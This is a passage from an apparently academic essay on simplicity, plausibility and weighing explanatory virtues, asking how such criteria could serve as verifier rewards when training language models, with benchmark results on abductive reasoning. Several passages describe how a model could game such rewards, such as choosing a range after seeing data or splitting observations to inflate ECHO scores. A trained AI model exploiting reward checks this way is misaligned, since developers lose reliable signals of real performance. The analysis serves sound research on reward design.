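Now take the rival hypothesis that the coin has an unknown bias *p*, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable. To find the probability of the data, we average over all these values:

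$$\int_0^1 \binom{10}{6}\,p^6(1-p)^4\,dp = \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.091$$

The data favor the fair coin by more than two to one, even though the rival's best-fitting value, *p* = 0.6, makes them more probable (0.251). This is because the rival spreads its probability evenly over all eleven possible numbers of heads, while the fair coin concentrates it on numbers near 5.

But suppose the rival restricts the bias to between 0.5 and 0.7, again with every value equally probable. The average is then about 0.234, and the rival wins. Only the range has changed; the rival still has one adjustable parameter, and the tosses are the same. The calculation does not determine which range to use. If we let a model choose the range after seeing the tosses, it could propose 0.59 to 0.61 and score about 0.25. To use this comparison as a reward, a developer therefore has to fix the range, or make the model commit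 to one, before the tosses are seen.

Kelly thinks that the Bayesian defence of simplicity is circular even if we give both hypotheses the same prior probability. If each has a prior of one half, the single value *p* = 0.5 gets a whole half. The unrestricted rival spreads its half over all the other values, so those between 0.59 and 0.61 share only 0.01. The comparison then favours the simple case because we favoured it in the prior. A Bayesian can reply that a hypothesis that makes a riskier prediction deserves more credit when the prediction comes true. That seems a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why we should put half our confidence in exactly 0.5. We have a good reason to do so for a coin, since we know how mints make coins, but nobody would do so for a drawing pin.

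### Short descriptions

Description length promises to apply to any hypothesis, whether or not it has parameters. Its standard definition comes from the theory of computation. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer, given suitable instructions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, relative to a universal machine *U*, is the length of the shortest program that makes *U* print *x*:

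$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. Since we can write any hypothesis as a string, we can in principle measure its complexity too.

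The definition mentions a machine, and different machines give different lengths. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

This is because we can write a translator that lets *U* run programs meant for *V*. Putting the translator in front of *V*'s shortest program for *x* gives a program that prints *x* on *U*, and the translator has the same length whatever *x* is. The same works in the other direction. Sterkenburg explains that, as a sequence gets longer, its complexity per digit therefore becomes the same on both machines.

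But a scientific hypothesis is one fairly short string, and for any given string, a change of machine can alter the complexity by any amount. Suppose that on machine *U*, hypothesis A has a complexity of 100 bits and hypothesis B has a complexity of 400. We can build a new machine *V* that works as follows:

1. If a program starts with 1, *V* prints B.
2. If a program starts with 0, *V* deletes the 0 and runs the rest as *U* would.

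*V* is universal, because it can do everything that *U* can with one extra digit. On *V*, B has a complexity of only 1 bit, while A has a complexity of 101. The theorem still holds, with a constant of at least 399. If we halved a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, as Solomonoff's method roughly does, A would be 2³⁰⁰ times as probable as B on *U*, but B would be 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as A on *V*. We can reverse the ranking of any two hypotheses in the same way.

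This is Goodman's riddle again. "All emeralds are grue" is a short sentence for someone who grew up with the word "grue", just as B is a short program on *V*. A natural objection is that *V* is rigged, because only someone who had already decided to favour B would choose it. This objection has some force in practice. *y* = *x*² is surely shorter than *y* = *x*² + 7(*x*−1)(*x*−2)(*x*−3) in ordinary programming languages, and a developer who chooses a language before seeing the hypotheses can't have rigged it for one of them. But the theorem does not identify which machines are rigged. Sterkenburg allows that someone might find a good argument for a most natural machine, but thinks it would look suspiciously like an argument for a particular inductive bias.

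A verifier couldn't use Kolmogorov complexity, because no program can compute it for every string. It would have to use a substitute, such as the length of a file after a standard program compresses it. Sterkenburg points out that any way of assigning probabilities corresponds to some code in which more probable strings have shorter descriptions. Every computable method of prediction therefore favours simplicity according to some code, and the advice to favour simplicity is empty until someone specifies which codes are legitimate.

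Language models may also have a built-in code. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who set the connections of a neural network at random and looked at which functions it computed. The network was far more likely to compute functions that a common compression method could describe briefly. This may help explain why such networks learn so well from real data. Sterkenburg calls the finding a starting point, because we still have to ask which kinds of data this particular bias suits.

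### Why should the simpler hypothesis be true?

Even if everyone agreed on a measure of simplicity, we would still need a reason to reward models for scoring well on it. Simple theories are easier to remember, calculate with and test, but that doesn't make them true. In *Parsimony*, Sober (2000) says a central puzzle is how simplicity can be relevant to whether a theory is true or predicts accurately. Kelly puts the puzzle as a dilemma. If we already know that the truth is simple, we don't need Occam's razor, and if we don't know this, we seem to have no right to assume it. Pointing out that simple theories are also more unified or more testable doesn't help, because a complex truth will lack those virtues too.

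Sober thinks the puzzle has solutions only in particular settings, and he names two in the abstract of his lecture *When is the simpler theory better?* One is model selection, as in Akaike's criterion. The other involves likelihoods, meaning how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. Suppose two students hand in essays that share an unusual paragraph. One hypothesis is that both copied from a single source, and the other is that each wrote the paragraph independently. The first is simpler, and it also makes the match far more probable. But simplicity counts here only because of what we know about how essays are written. If the teacher had told the whole class to include that paragraph, the match would be no evidence of copying.

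Norton extends his rejection of universal rules of induction to simplicity. In *Model Selection* he argues that scientists who appeal to simplicity are really relying on background facts. He also warns against drawing general lessons from Akaike's criterion, because it deals with noisy data and the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy did not depend essentially on noise. If Sober and Norton are right, a developer should not look for one simplicity score to use in every science, and a score for a subject that people know little about deserves little trust.

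Kelly offers a general answer that doesn't assume the truth is simple. He compares methods by how directly they lead to the truth, counting the false theories a scientist accepts along the way, how often the scientist retracts a theory, and how late the retractions come. Suppose a scientist is looking for the form of a polynomial law as measurements gradually become more precise. If the law is a straight line with a tiny slope, it will look flat until the measurements are good enough to show the slope. If the law is also very slightly curved, the curvature may take even longer to appear. Kelly calls such discoveries effects. An effect may appear arbitrarily late, but it never appears if it isn't real. Kelly proves that it is efficient to accept the theory with only the effects seen so far and keep it until a new effect appears. If we group the possible worlds by how many effects are still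 to come, no method that eventually finds the truth does better by these measures in the worst case of any group. Any method that departs from this policy does worse in the worst case at some stage, unless it departs only by suspending judgement before it first accepts the simplest theory.

Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, illustrates the idea with emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are green until some unknown time and blue from then on. Someone who starts by believing they are all green, and gives that up only if a blue one turns up, will change their mind at most once. Someone who starts by predicting a switch to blue in 2050 may have to change their mind twice, first when emeralds are still green in 2050 and again if they later turn up blue. Kelly (2004) compares following the razor to driving to a freeway, where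 the best route may start by heading away from your destination.

The answer has an important advantage over description length, because rewriting the hypotheses in terms of "grue" and "bleen" doesn't change how many retractions each method risks. But the result depends on which hypotheses we start with. Suppose instead that emeralds are either green until 2050 and blue afterwards, or follow this pattern until some unknown time and then have the opposite colour from the one it predicts. "All emeralds are green" is now an exception, in which the pattern fails in 2050. Someone who predicts a switch in 2050 will change their mind at most once, while someone who expects only green emeralds may have to do so twice. We have good reasons to start with the first list and not the second, but they do not come from Kelly's theorem.

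Kelly also acknowledges that the razor is not always best on average. Suppose the question is whether an effect exists. The razor's method is to answer "no" until the effect appears. A bolder method answers "yes" at first and changes to "no" if nothing has appeared after a year. If the effect has a 60 percent chance of appearing within the year, a 10 percent chance of appearing later and a 30 percent chance of not existing, the razor's method averages 0.7 retractions and the bolder method averages 0.5. The razor's method would do better if the effect were improbable, but assuming that would mean assuming that the truth is simple.

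Fitzpatrick's main objection is that efficiency gives us no confidence in the theory we currently hold. Engineers who certify an aircraft rely on aerodynamics to be right about its next flight. If it is wrong, it hardly helps them that physicists will reach the truth with as few changes of mind as possible. This objection seems right, and it means that Kelly's theorem could support training a model to change its hypotheses as few times as possible over a long investigation, but not giving a single answer a higher reward because it is simpler. Fitzpatrick adds that the theorem doesn't help us choose between theories that fit all possible data equally well, since no method is guaranteed to find the true one.

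Some people have tried to justify favouring simplicity with Solomonoff's weighted average of all computable methods, which learns every computable pattern and can give more weight to methods with shorter programs. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that this guarantee comes from including every method, not from favouring the short ones, so it doesn't prove that favouring simplicity works. The bound on the average's extra loss, which was 3 bits for a pool of eight equally weighted methods, is log₂(1/*w*) bits for a method with weight *w*. If a simple method has a weight of 1/2 and a complex one has 1/1,024, the bounds are 1 bit and 10 bits. Swapping the weights swaps the bounds, but both are still constants that hardly matter over a long enough sequence, so the only real assumption is that the pattern is computable.

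Critics object that Solomonoff's method depends on the choice of machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders reply to the first objection that the predictions of different versions converge as data accumulate, and to the second that we can compute approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth points out that these replies are incompatible, because the approximations do not always converge with one another. A verifier could only use an approximation, so its designer would remain responsible for the choice of machine.

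### A benchmark that rewards economy

Even without a general justification for preferring simplicity, a test can make the simplest hypothesis the right answer by design. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) does this with a benchmark called INABHYD. Each problem describes a small fictional world whose kinds form a tree. For example, rats and squirrels could fall under rodents, and rodents under mammals, though the real problems use invented names such as "dalpist" and "gergit" so that models can't rely on prior knowledge of animals. Some of the facts are hidden, and the model must propose hypotheses that explain a list of observations that follow from them.

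Sun and Saparov measure weak accuracy, which requires only that the hypotheses explain every observation, and strong accuracy, which requires them to match the hidden facts exactly. They also give each set of hypotheses *H* a quality score. Let *n*(*h*) be the number of times that hypothesis *h* appears in the proofs of the observations, and let *H*\* be the set of hidden facts. If *H* explains all the observations, its score is

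$$q(H) = \frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} n(h)}{\frac{1}{|H^*|}\sum_{h \in H^*} n(h)}$$

and otherwise it is 0. The formula divides the average amount of work done by each proposed hypothesis by the average done by each hidden fact. In their worked example, the hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. Each appears three times in the proofs, for an average of 3. A model proposes the first two, but replaces the third with separate claims that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals, and adds that all cats are hairy. These five hypotheses appear 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, for an average of 2. The score is 2/3, or about 0.67.

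Sun and Saparov tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3 from OpenAI. With a single hidden fact and the shallowest trees, all seven were more than 80 percent accurate on both measures. With several hidden facts, adding a second level to the tree reduced accuracy from above 80 percent to below 50 percent for nearly all the models tested without special prompting, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than the older Llama 3 70B. On shallow trees, they often explained nearly all the observations but found the simplest explanation much less often, and this gap appeared in every model and setting. The most common mistake was to add unnecessary hypotheses, such as proposing both that every gomper is rainy and that every dropant is rainy, when the problem already states that dropants are gompers.

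The models trained with RLVR did moderately better, but we can't tell how much of the difference is due to that training, because GPT-5.4 and Llama 3 70B differ in many other ways. Sun and Saparov did not use the quality score as a reward, but they did train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate correct answers, which raised its strong accuracy by 11 percentage points on the shallowest trees and by 1.5 points on the deepest. This suggests that a model can learn the benchmark's standard of simplicity to some extent, at least in easy cases.

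That standard's connection to truth is less clear. To justify the score, Sun and Saparov make what they call a "mild assumption", that a theory is more probable whenever it needs fewer axioms. But this is Occam's razor itself, with simplicity measured by the number of axioms. In 79 percent of cases, the score ranked highest the hypothesis that people preferred, compared with 51 percent for a rule based on length. But the instructions had told people to choose the most concise explanation, so this result mainly shows that the score measures conciseness.

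Different hypotheses can also get the same score. In one published problem, three gergits are moderate, every gergit is a dalpist, and the hidden fact is that every gergit is moderate. A model could instead propose that every dalpist is moderate. This hypothesis explains the same three observations and appears in the same number of proofs, so the formula gives it the same score. But strong accuracy would count it as wrong, even though nothing in the problem rules it out.

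### Few exceptions or short rules

In a second benchmark, a model has to explain exceptions to a rule. "Birds fly unless they are abnormal" is consistent with any number of flightless birds if we call each of them abnormal. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives a model several small worlds of 9 to 12 objects and a rule of this kind that some of the objects break. The model has to write one logical formula that defines "abnormal" in all the worlds. A program checks whether the rule holds for every object that is not abnormal under the formula.

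A model could always pass this check by calling everything abnormal. Passing therefore says very little, and the ranking has to come from a measure of economy. Batzoglou counts how many objects the formula calls abnormal and compares this with the smallest number that would have saved the rule in each world, which the program can calculate. He also records the size of the formula, roughly the number of symbols in it, and tests it on five new worlds. These are the results for four of the eleven models, from early 2026:

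| Model | Valid in the given worlds | Extra exceptions per world | Formula size | Valid in the new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 0.42 | 65.9 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 1.05 | 14.7 | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95% | 1.51 | 11.0 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96% | 1.55 | 10.8 | 81% |

GPT-5.4's explanations were the simplest by number of exceptions but the most complex by length of formula. It often avoided exceptions by listing special cases that happened to fit the worlds it had seen, and most of its long formulas failed in new worlds. Across all the models, formulas no longer than the one Batzoglou used to build the problem stayed valid in 85 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for longer ones. If a developer used GRPO to reward models only for making few exceptions, training would push them towards formulas like GPT-5.4's.

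The benchmark favours short formulas in two ways, so its results don't show that short formulas are the better guide to truth. Batzoglou generated the worlds from a library of fairly compact formula templates, so a compact formula always works in them. And a formula that calls more objects abnormal is less likely to fail in a new world, because its rule has fewer chances to be wrong. A formula that calls everything abnormal needs very few symbols and would never fail. The developer therefore has to penalize both length and exceptions, and decide how many extra symbols to accept for one fewer exception.

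Sun and Saparov, and separately Batzoglou, could give exact simplicity scores because they had chosen a logical language and the hypotheses it could express before any model saw a problem. A developer can do the same wherever the people in a field already share a vocabulary and roughly agree on which hypotheses are worth considering, and a model can then learn to find the simple ones. The choice of language becomes contested when rival theories use different vocabularies. In 1915, a program that measured length in Newton's terms would have needed pages of geometry to state Einstein's theory. If the program had instead taken curved space-time as basic, Einstein's law would have had a short description and Newton's an awkward one. Someone would have had to choose between these languages before the program could score either theory, and that choice was a large part of what physicists were arguing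 about.

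## Plausibility and the weighing of explanatory virtues

A hypothesis can be simple, fit the evidence perfectly and still be hard to believe. If a lawn is wet in the morning, the hypothesis that a helicopter emptied a tank of water over it during the night is simple and would explain the wet grass. We dismiss it because of what we know about helicopters and lawns. A hypothesis is plausible to the extent that it fits our background knowledge, and Bayesians represent its plausibility by its prior probability. As Okasha explains in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011), they rank rival hypotheses by the product of prior and likelihood. A program that ranks hypotheses this way therefore needs their priors.

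### Where priors come from

Some prior probabilities are easy to find. When a test result fits two diseases equally well, a program can look up how common each disease is. If one affects 1 in 100 patients and the other 1 in 10,000, the first is 100 times as probable. But these rates depend on which patients we count. If the patient has just returned from a region where the rarer disease is widespread, that disease may be more probable, so someone has to decide which facts about the patient define the comparison group. A new scientific theory often has no comparison group. For example, when Einstein presented general relativity in 1915, nobody could look up what share of geometric theories of gravity had turned out to be true.

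Bayesians often reply that prior probabilities matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose two scientists compare a hypothesis with its only rival. One gives the hypothesis a prior of 0.9 and the other 0.01. Each new result is twice as probable under the hypothesis as under its rival. Ten such results multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the first scientist's probability to 0.9999 and the second's to 0.91. After twenty results, both are above 0.9999.

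This convergence depends on the priors and the evidence. Someone who gives the hypothesis a prior of exactly 0 will stay at 0 whatever the results. If each result is only 1 percent more probable under the hypothesis, it takes about 700 results to shift the odds as much as the ten stronger results did. And if the hypothesis and its rival make every result equally probable, as the three causal graphs do with patient records, the scientists will still assign the hypothesis probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 after ten million records.

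Their opinions may even diverge if they disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose a laboratory reports that its subjects can read minds. Someone who trusts the laboratory will become more confident in telepathy, while a sceptic will mostly trust the laboratory less. Further reports from the laboratory could widen the gap.

When evidence makes different priors converge, the choice of prior hardly matters, because the evidence ranks the hypotheses almost by itself. A reward for plausibility therefore depends most on its priors when the evidence cannot correct them, which makes it awkward for a developer to use.

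### Fodor on confirmation

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that no ordinary computation could assess plausibility. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he claimed that scientists may draw on any belief to confirm a hypothesis. He thought that even botany constrains astronomy in principle, if we can find a way to connect them. Gillies's remark that nobody needed to know about bees to calculate the orbit of Uranus doesn't refute this, because Fodor's claim is about what might turn out to be relevant. For example, in the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the earth's loss of heat that it was too young for natural selection to have produced today's species. Physicists later used radioactivity to date rocks and found that the earth was far older, so facts about atoms turned out to matter to a theory about living things.

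Fodor also claimed that how well the evidence confirms a hypothesis depends on properties of the whole belief system. For example, the hypothesis that the earth moves made astronomy simpler in some ways but harder to reconcile with the fact that stones fall straight down. We can't tell from that hypothesis alone whether it made our beliefs simpler overall.

Fodor developed the difficulty in a later book, *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He was discussing the theory that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations, with each step depending only on the form of the representations it works on. But the form of a belief doesn't determine how much it would simplify or complicate our other beliefs. A computer could process the entire belief system at every step, but this would be hopelessly slow. If it consulted only some beliefs, it might miss the relevant one. *Yes, it does*,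 a reply to Fodor, distinguishes the problem of global properties, such as simplicity, from the problem of finding what is relevant.

Steven Pinker, whose account of the mind was Fodor's main target, replied in *So how does the mind work* that Fodor had confused common sense with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. Ordinary people don't connect botany with astronomy, so a theory of their minds need not explain how they could. This is a reasonable defence of psychology, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to reward scientific hypotheses.

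Language models are a better answer. Each step inside a model is simple arithmetic, so the computation is entirely local. But training on a wide range of text has shaped the numbers it uses, and a mechanism called attention lets any part of the prompt affect how the model processes the rest. Nobody has to list in advance which beliefs bear on helicopters and lawns. A model asked to choose between the helicopter and rain will choose rain, without searching through its knowledge one belief at a time. Fodor was therefore too pessimistic about what computation can draw on.

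However, a model that draws on background knowledge may still weigh it incorrectly. Floridi (2025) argues that models only appear to reason abductively, because they learned from texts in which people did so, and that they cannot discern truth or verify explanations. That goes too far for a model that can run an experiment or call a proof checker, but models do learn what is plausible largely from people's writing.

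A model can also predict well without having learned a good theory. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *Abduction, Judgment, and Algorithms*, think models may come to simulate human abduction, but cite evidence from Vafa and colleagues that models often miss the underlying causal structure. In one experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a small model that learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

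A language model can give any hypothesis a plausibility score, but the score will be biased toward the views in its training text. A model trained on everything written before 1543, when Copernicus published his system, would presumably have given a very low score to the hypothesis that the earth moves. Most astronomers at the time also thought it very implausible, and they had good reasons.

### Kuhn's five values

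The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn used the case of Copernicus to argue that good reasons can point in different directions. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a 1977 essay, lists five characteristics of a good theory:

- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories.
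- Scope: its consequences extend well beyond what it was designed to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads to new phenomena or to new relationships among known ones.

Kuhn's list includes consistency with accepted theories, which is close to plausibility, but not plausibility itself. He agreed with the traditional view that these values are essential to science, but denied that they settle which theory to choose, because each value is imprecise and they conflict with one another.

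Simplicity is an imprecise criterion. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in Copernicus's system as in Ptolemy's, so neither was simpler for a working astronomer. But Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of the planets' motions, while Ptolemy needed two. Accuracy can be just as imprecise. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which phlogiston chemists had scarcely tried to do. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other much more than the ores they come from, which the oxygen theory could not. To choose the more accurate theory, a chemist first had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

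The choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus also shows the conflict. The accepted physics of the time explained falling stones, water pumps and the slow drift of clouds, and it required a stationary earth. Consistency therefore favoured Ptolemy, while simplicity, if we count circles, favoured Copernicus. Accuracy favoured neither until Johannes Kepler revised the Copernican system more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Kuhn points out that Kepler would never have made those improvements without already having other reasons to prefer a sun-centred system. In 1543, a reward for accuracy and consistency would have trained a model to abandon the hypothesis that later became more accurate.

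Kuhn concluded that two scientists can share all five values, weigh them differently and choose different theories without either being irrational. Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to calling such criteria "values" or "virtues" because this suggests that people are free to choose them and can legitimately differ. If Norton is right that appeals to simplicity rest on background facts, some of these disagreements have a correct answer, but a programmer still needs to know it before writing the verifier.

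### Three theories in a cycle

Okasha points out that Kuhn never said a rule for choosing theories was impossible. He thought there were many acceptable rules and no neutral way to pick one. Okasha asks whether there may be none at all. He compares the problem to an election in which the criteria are the voters and the theories are the candidates. Suppose three criteria rank three theories like this:

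| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Preferring whichever theory is better on most criteria can produce a cycle in which no theory is best. For example, A may beat B on accuracy and scope, B may beat C on accuracy and simplicity, and C may beat A on simplicity and scope. If a verifier gave each theory one point for every rival it beat, all three would get one point, and GRPO would get no training signal from them. If the verifier ran a knockout contest, the winner would depend on the order, since C wins if A faces B first and A wins if B faces C first.

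In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no better rule can avoid every problem of this kind. In Okasha's version, a rule takes each criterion's ranking of the theories and produces an overall ranking. We would like it to meet four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: it produces an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories.
- Weak Pareto: if one theory is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
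- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion is decisive whenever it prefers one theory to another.

With three or more theories, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority rule fails because it produces no ranking in the cycle. We could avoid cycles by giving each theory two points for a first place and one for a second, but this violates independence. Suppose accuracy and simplicity both give the order A, B, C, and scope gives B, C, A. A and B then tie on four points. If C drops to last place on scope, A moves up to second and wins five points to four, although every criterion still ranks A and B in the same order.

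Okasha thinks fit to the data should not always override simplicity, because with noisy data the best-fitting curve is often too complicated. Many developers would be tempted to rank hypotheses by fit and use simplicity only to break ties, a rule that meets the other three conditions but makes fit a dictator, since simplicity can never change the ranking of two hypotheses that differ in fit.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejects the demand for an unrestricted domain, which would require a rule to handle every conceivable combination of rankings. He argues that new data can change which theory fits best, but not which of two given theories is simpler. In his miniature science with seven theories and two criteria, fit and simplicity, an unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion combinations, but at most 511 can occur.

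Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts this criticism but replies that Arrow's result often survives on smaller domains. John Weymark found a rule that meets the remaining conditions when there are two criteria, neither allows ties, and one has a fixed ranking. But he also showed that, among any three theories, a single criterion always decides the order of at least one pair. Morreau himself proved a variant of Arrow's theorem for rules that must work on many different sets of theories. This is closer to a developer's situation, since one reward has to score answers to thousands of different problems.

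### Scores instead of rankings

The most promising way out comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that Arrow's result depends on how little information rankings contain. A ranking doesn't record whether A is slightly or vastly more accurate than B, or how a gain in accuracy compares with a loss in simplicity. With scores that are comparable across criteria, some rules do meet the conditions. Okasha shows that two familiar methods, Bayesian ranking and Akaike's criterion, avoid Arrow's result this way.

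Replacing rankings with numbers isn't enough. Suppose theory A scores 2 for accuracy and 3 for scope, while theory B scores 1 and 5. If we add the scores, B wins by 6 to 5. If we measure accuracy in units a tenth of the size, the totals become 23 for A and 15 for B, so A wins. Multiplying the scores is safer, because A wins by 6 to 5 in the old units and by 60 to 50 in the new ones. But multiplying requires a true zero for each criterion, so that it makes sense to call one theory twice as accurate as another.

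Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that we rarely have such scores. In the 1940s, for example, biologists disagreed about whether genes were made of protein or DNA, and neither hypothesis had parameters to count. We may be able to say that one theory is more fruitful than another, but hardly that it is 30 percent more fruitful. Okasha largely agrees. Sen's solution works in statistics, where we already have good numbers, but it may not be available for the large theoretical disputes that interested Kuhn.

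Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes a compromise in which scientists grade each theory on each criterion with words such as "good" or "fair", as reviewers already do. He shows that infinitely many rules then meet a list of conditions much like Arrow's, and he narrows them to one by adding a condition that limits the effect of mistaken grades. This rule, majority judgment, compares the theories' median grades and breaks ties using the grades on either side of the median.

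He suggests that an astronomer around 1600 might have graded Ptolemy's theory good on accuracy, good on consistency and fair on simplicity, and Copernicus's good, bad and very good. Both theories have a median grade of "good", and Ptolemy's wins the tie-break because its other grades lie closer together. If the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Copernicus's theory wins. So even with a unique rule, someone has to choose the weights.

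### What the weights decide

The effect is just as clear with numerical scores. Suppose theory 1 scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.4 on simplicity, while theory 2 scores 0.6 and 0.8. The overall score is a weighted average:

| Weights (accuracy, simplicity) | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The theories tie when accuracy has a weight of 4/7, or about 0.571. If a group contains only these two answers, GRPO gives the one with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference. Raising the weight on accuracy from 0.57 to 0.58 therefore switches the training from favouring theory 2 to favouring theory 1 just as strongly.

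The scale matters as much as the weights. If the simplicity scores were 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 0.4 and 0.8, equal weights would favour theory 1 by 0.75 to 0.70. A developer who spreads out the scores on one criterion is in effect giving it more weight.

A cautious developer could reward one theory over another only when it is better on every criterion. Kuhn would presumably have no objection, but the verifier could not rank theory 1 against theory 2, or Ptolemy's theory against Copernicus's. Alternatively, the developer could infer the weights from past choices. Carrier, in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, argues that when scientists choose between theories that fit the same evidence, their choice reveals which other virtues they value. A program might be able to estimate the weights from enough such choices, but they would be the weights of a particular community, and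 Kuhn's point was that members of a community weigh the virtues differently.

If we know what we want from a theory and how each virtue contributes to it, we can work out how much weight each virtue should get. Akaike, for example, derived his penalty for extra parameters from the goal of predicting new data. For most virtues and most sciences, nobody has done this calculation, and it isn't clear that anyone could.

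### A program that weighs explanations

In 1989, the philosopher Paul Thagard tried to mechanise the whole judgement with a program called ECHO. The user enters the evidence and hypotheses, and states which hypotheses explain which pieces of evidence and which contradict each other. ECHO represents each hypothesis and piece of evidence as a unit in a network, with an activation between −1 and 1. A positive link joins a hypothesis to whatever it explains, and a negative link joins rivals. Evidence gets extra activation from a special unit that is always on. If several hypotheses are needed to explain something, their links are weaker, which favours simpler explanations.

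The program then updates all the activations repeatedly until they settle. If $a$ is a unit's current activation, $d$ is a decay rate and $n$ is the sum of its neighbours' activations multiplied by the weights of the links, the new activation is

$$a(1-d) + n(1-a) \quad \text{if } n > 0, \qquad a(1-d) + n(1+a) \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

ECHO accepts hypotheses that end above zero and rejects those that end below it. Thagard ran it on several famous disputes, and it accepted Lavoisier's theory over phlogiston and Darwin's over creation.

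Which hypotheses the program accepts can depend on its settings. Suppose hypothesis 1 explains three pieces of evidence and its rival, hypothesis 2, explains two. For simplicity, the evidence stays at an activation of 1, both hypotheses start at 0, the decay rate is 0.05, and each positive link is 0.04. With a negative link of −0.06 between the rivals, they settle at 0.65 and 0.45, so the program accepts two hypotheses that contradict each other. If that link is −0.2 instead, they settle at 0.83 and −0.63, and the program rejects hypothesis 2.

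The input matters even more. If the user splits one of the observations that hypothesis 2 explains into three, hypothesis 2 has four positive links and hypothesis 1 has three. With the same link of −0.2, hypothesis 1 falls to −0.49 and hypothesis 2 rises to 0.84, only because the user divided the same evidence more finely. Thagard based his input for the chemical dispute on Lavoisier's own attack on phlogiston, an unlikely source for a fair list of what the phlogiston theory explained.

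ECHO shows that a program can balance scope, simplicity and conflict between hypotheses in a single calculation, but it would be easy to exploit as a verifier. A model that supplied its own list of observations could learn to split them up to raise its score, and a model that supplied its own explanatory links could link its hypothesis to every observation. The developer would have to set the list of observations in advance and find another way to check what explains what.

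### A measure of explanatory power

In 2011, Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger proposed a formula for one part of explanatory quality, which is how much a hypothesis reduces our surprise at the evidence. The explanatory power of a hypothesis $h$ for evidence $e$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h) = \frac{P(h|e) - P(h|\neg e)}{P(h|e) + P(h|\neg e)}$$

where $P(h|e)$ is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence and $P(h|\neg e)$ is its probability if the evidence had not occurred. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0 if the hypothesis makes no difference to how probable the evidence is. Schupbach and Sprenger derived the formula from several conditions that they thought any such measure should satisfy.

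Suppose it rains on 15 percent of nights, the grass is wet on 20 percent of mornings, and rain leaves it wet 90 percent of the time. The probability that it rained is then 0.675 if the grass is wet and about 0.019 if it is dry. The explanatory power of rain is

$$\frac{0.675 - 0.019}{0.675 + 0.019} \approx 0.95$$

Suppose the helicopter comes one night in a million and always leaves the grass wet. The probability that it came is 0.000005 if the grass is wet and 0 if the grass is dry, so its explanatory power is exactly 1, which is higher than rain's.

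This is not a mistake in the formula. The prior probability of the hypothesis cancels out, leaving

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h) = \frac{P(e|h) - P(e)}{P(e|h) + P(e) - 2\,P(e|h)\,P(e)}$$

which depends only on how probable the evidence is with and without the hypothesis. Schupbach and Sprenger meant to measure power separately from plausibility, and there is nothing wrong with doing that. But a model rewarded only for explanatory power would learn to propose whatever makes the evidence certain, including helicopters.

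For a given body of evidence, the measure also ranks hypotheses as their likelihoods do. The three causal graphs, which can give the patient records the same probability, therefore have the same explanatory power. A hypothesis can also score well without explaining the evidence. A falling barometer makes a storm much more probable, so it would score well as an explanation of the storm, although it doesn't cause it. Schupbach and Sprenger assume that someone has already established that the hypothesis would be an explanation if it were true.

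The formula is still useful where we know the probabilities, because it distinguishes a hypothesis that makes the evidence likely from one that merely permits it. It does not help choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, and a verifier would have to combine it with a prior, which brings back the problem of where priors come from.

### Signs of truth or conveniences

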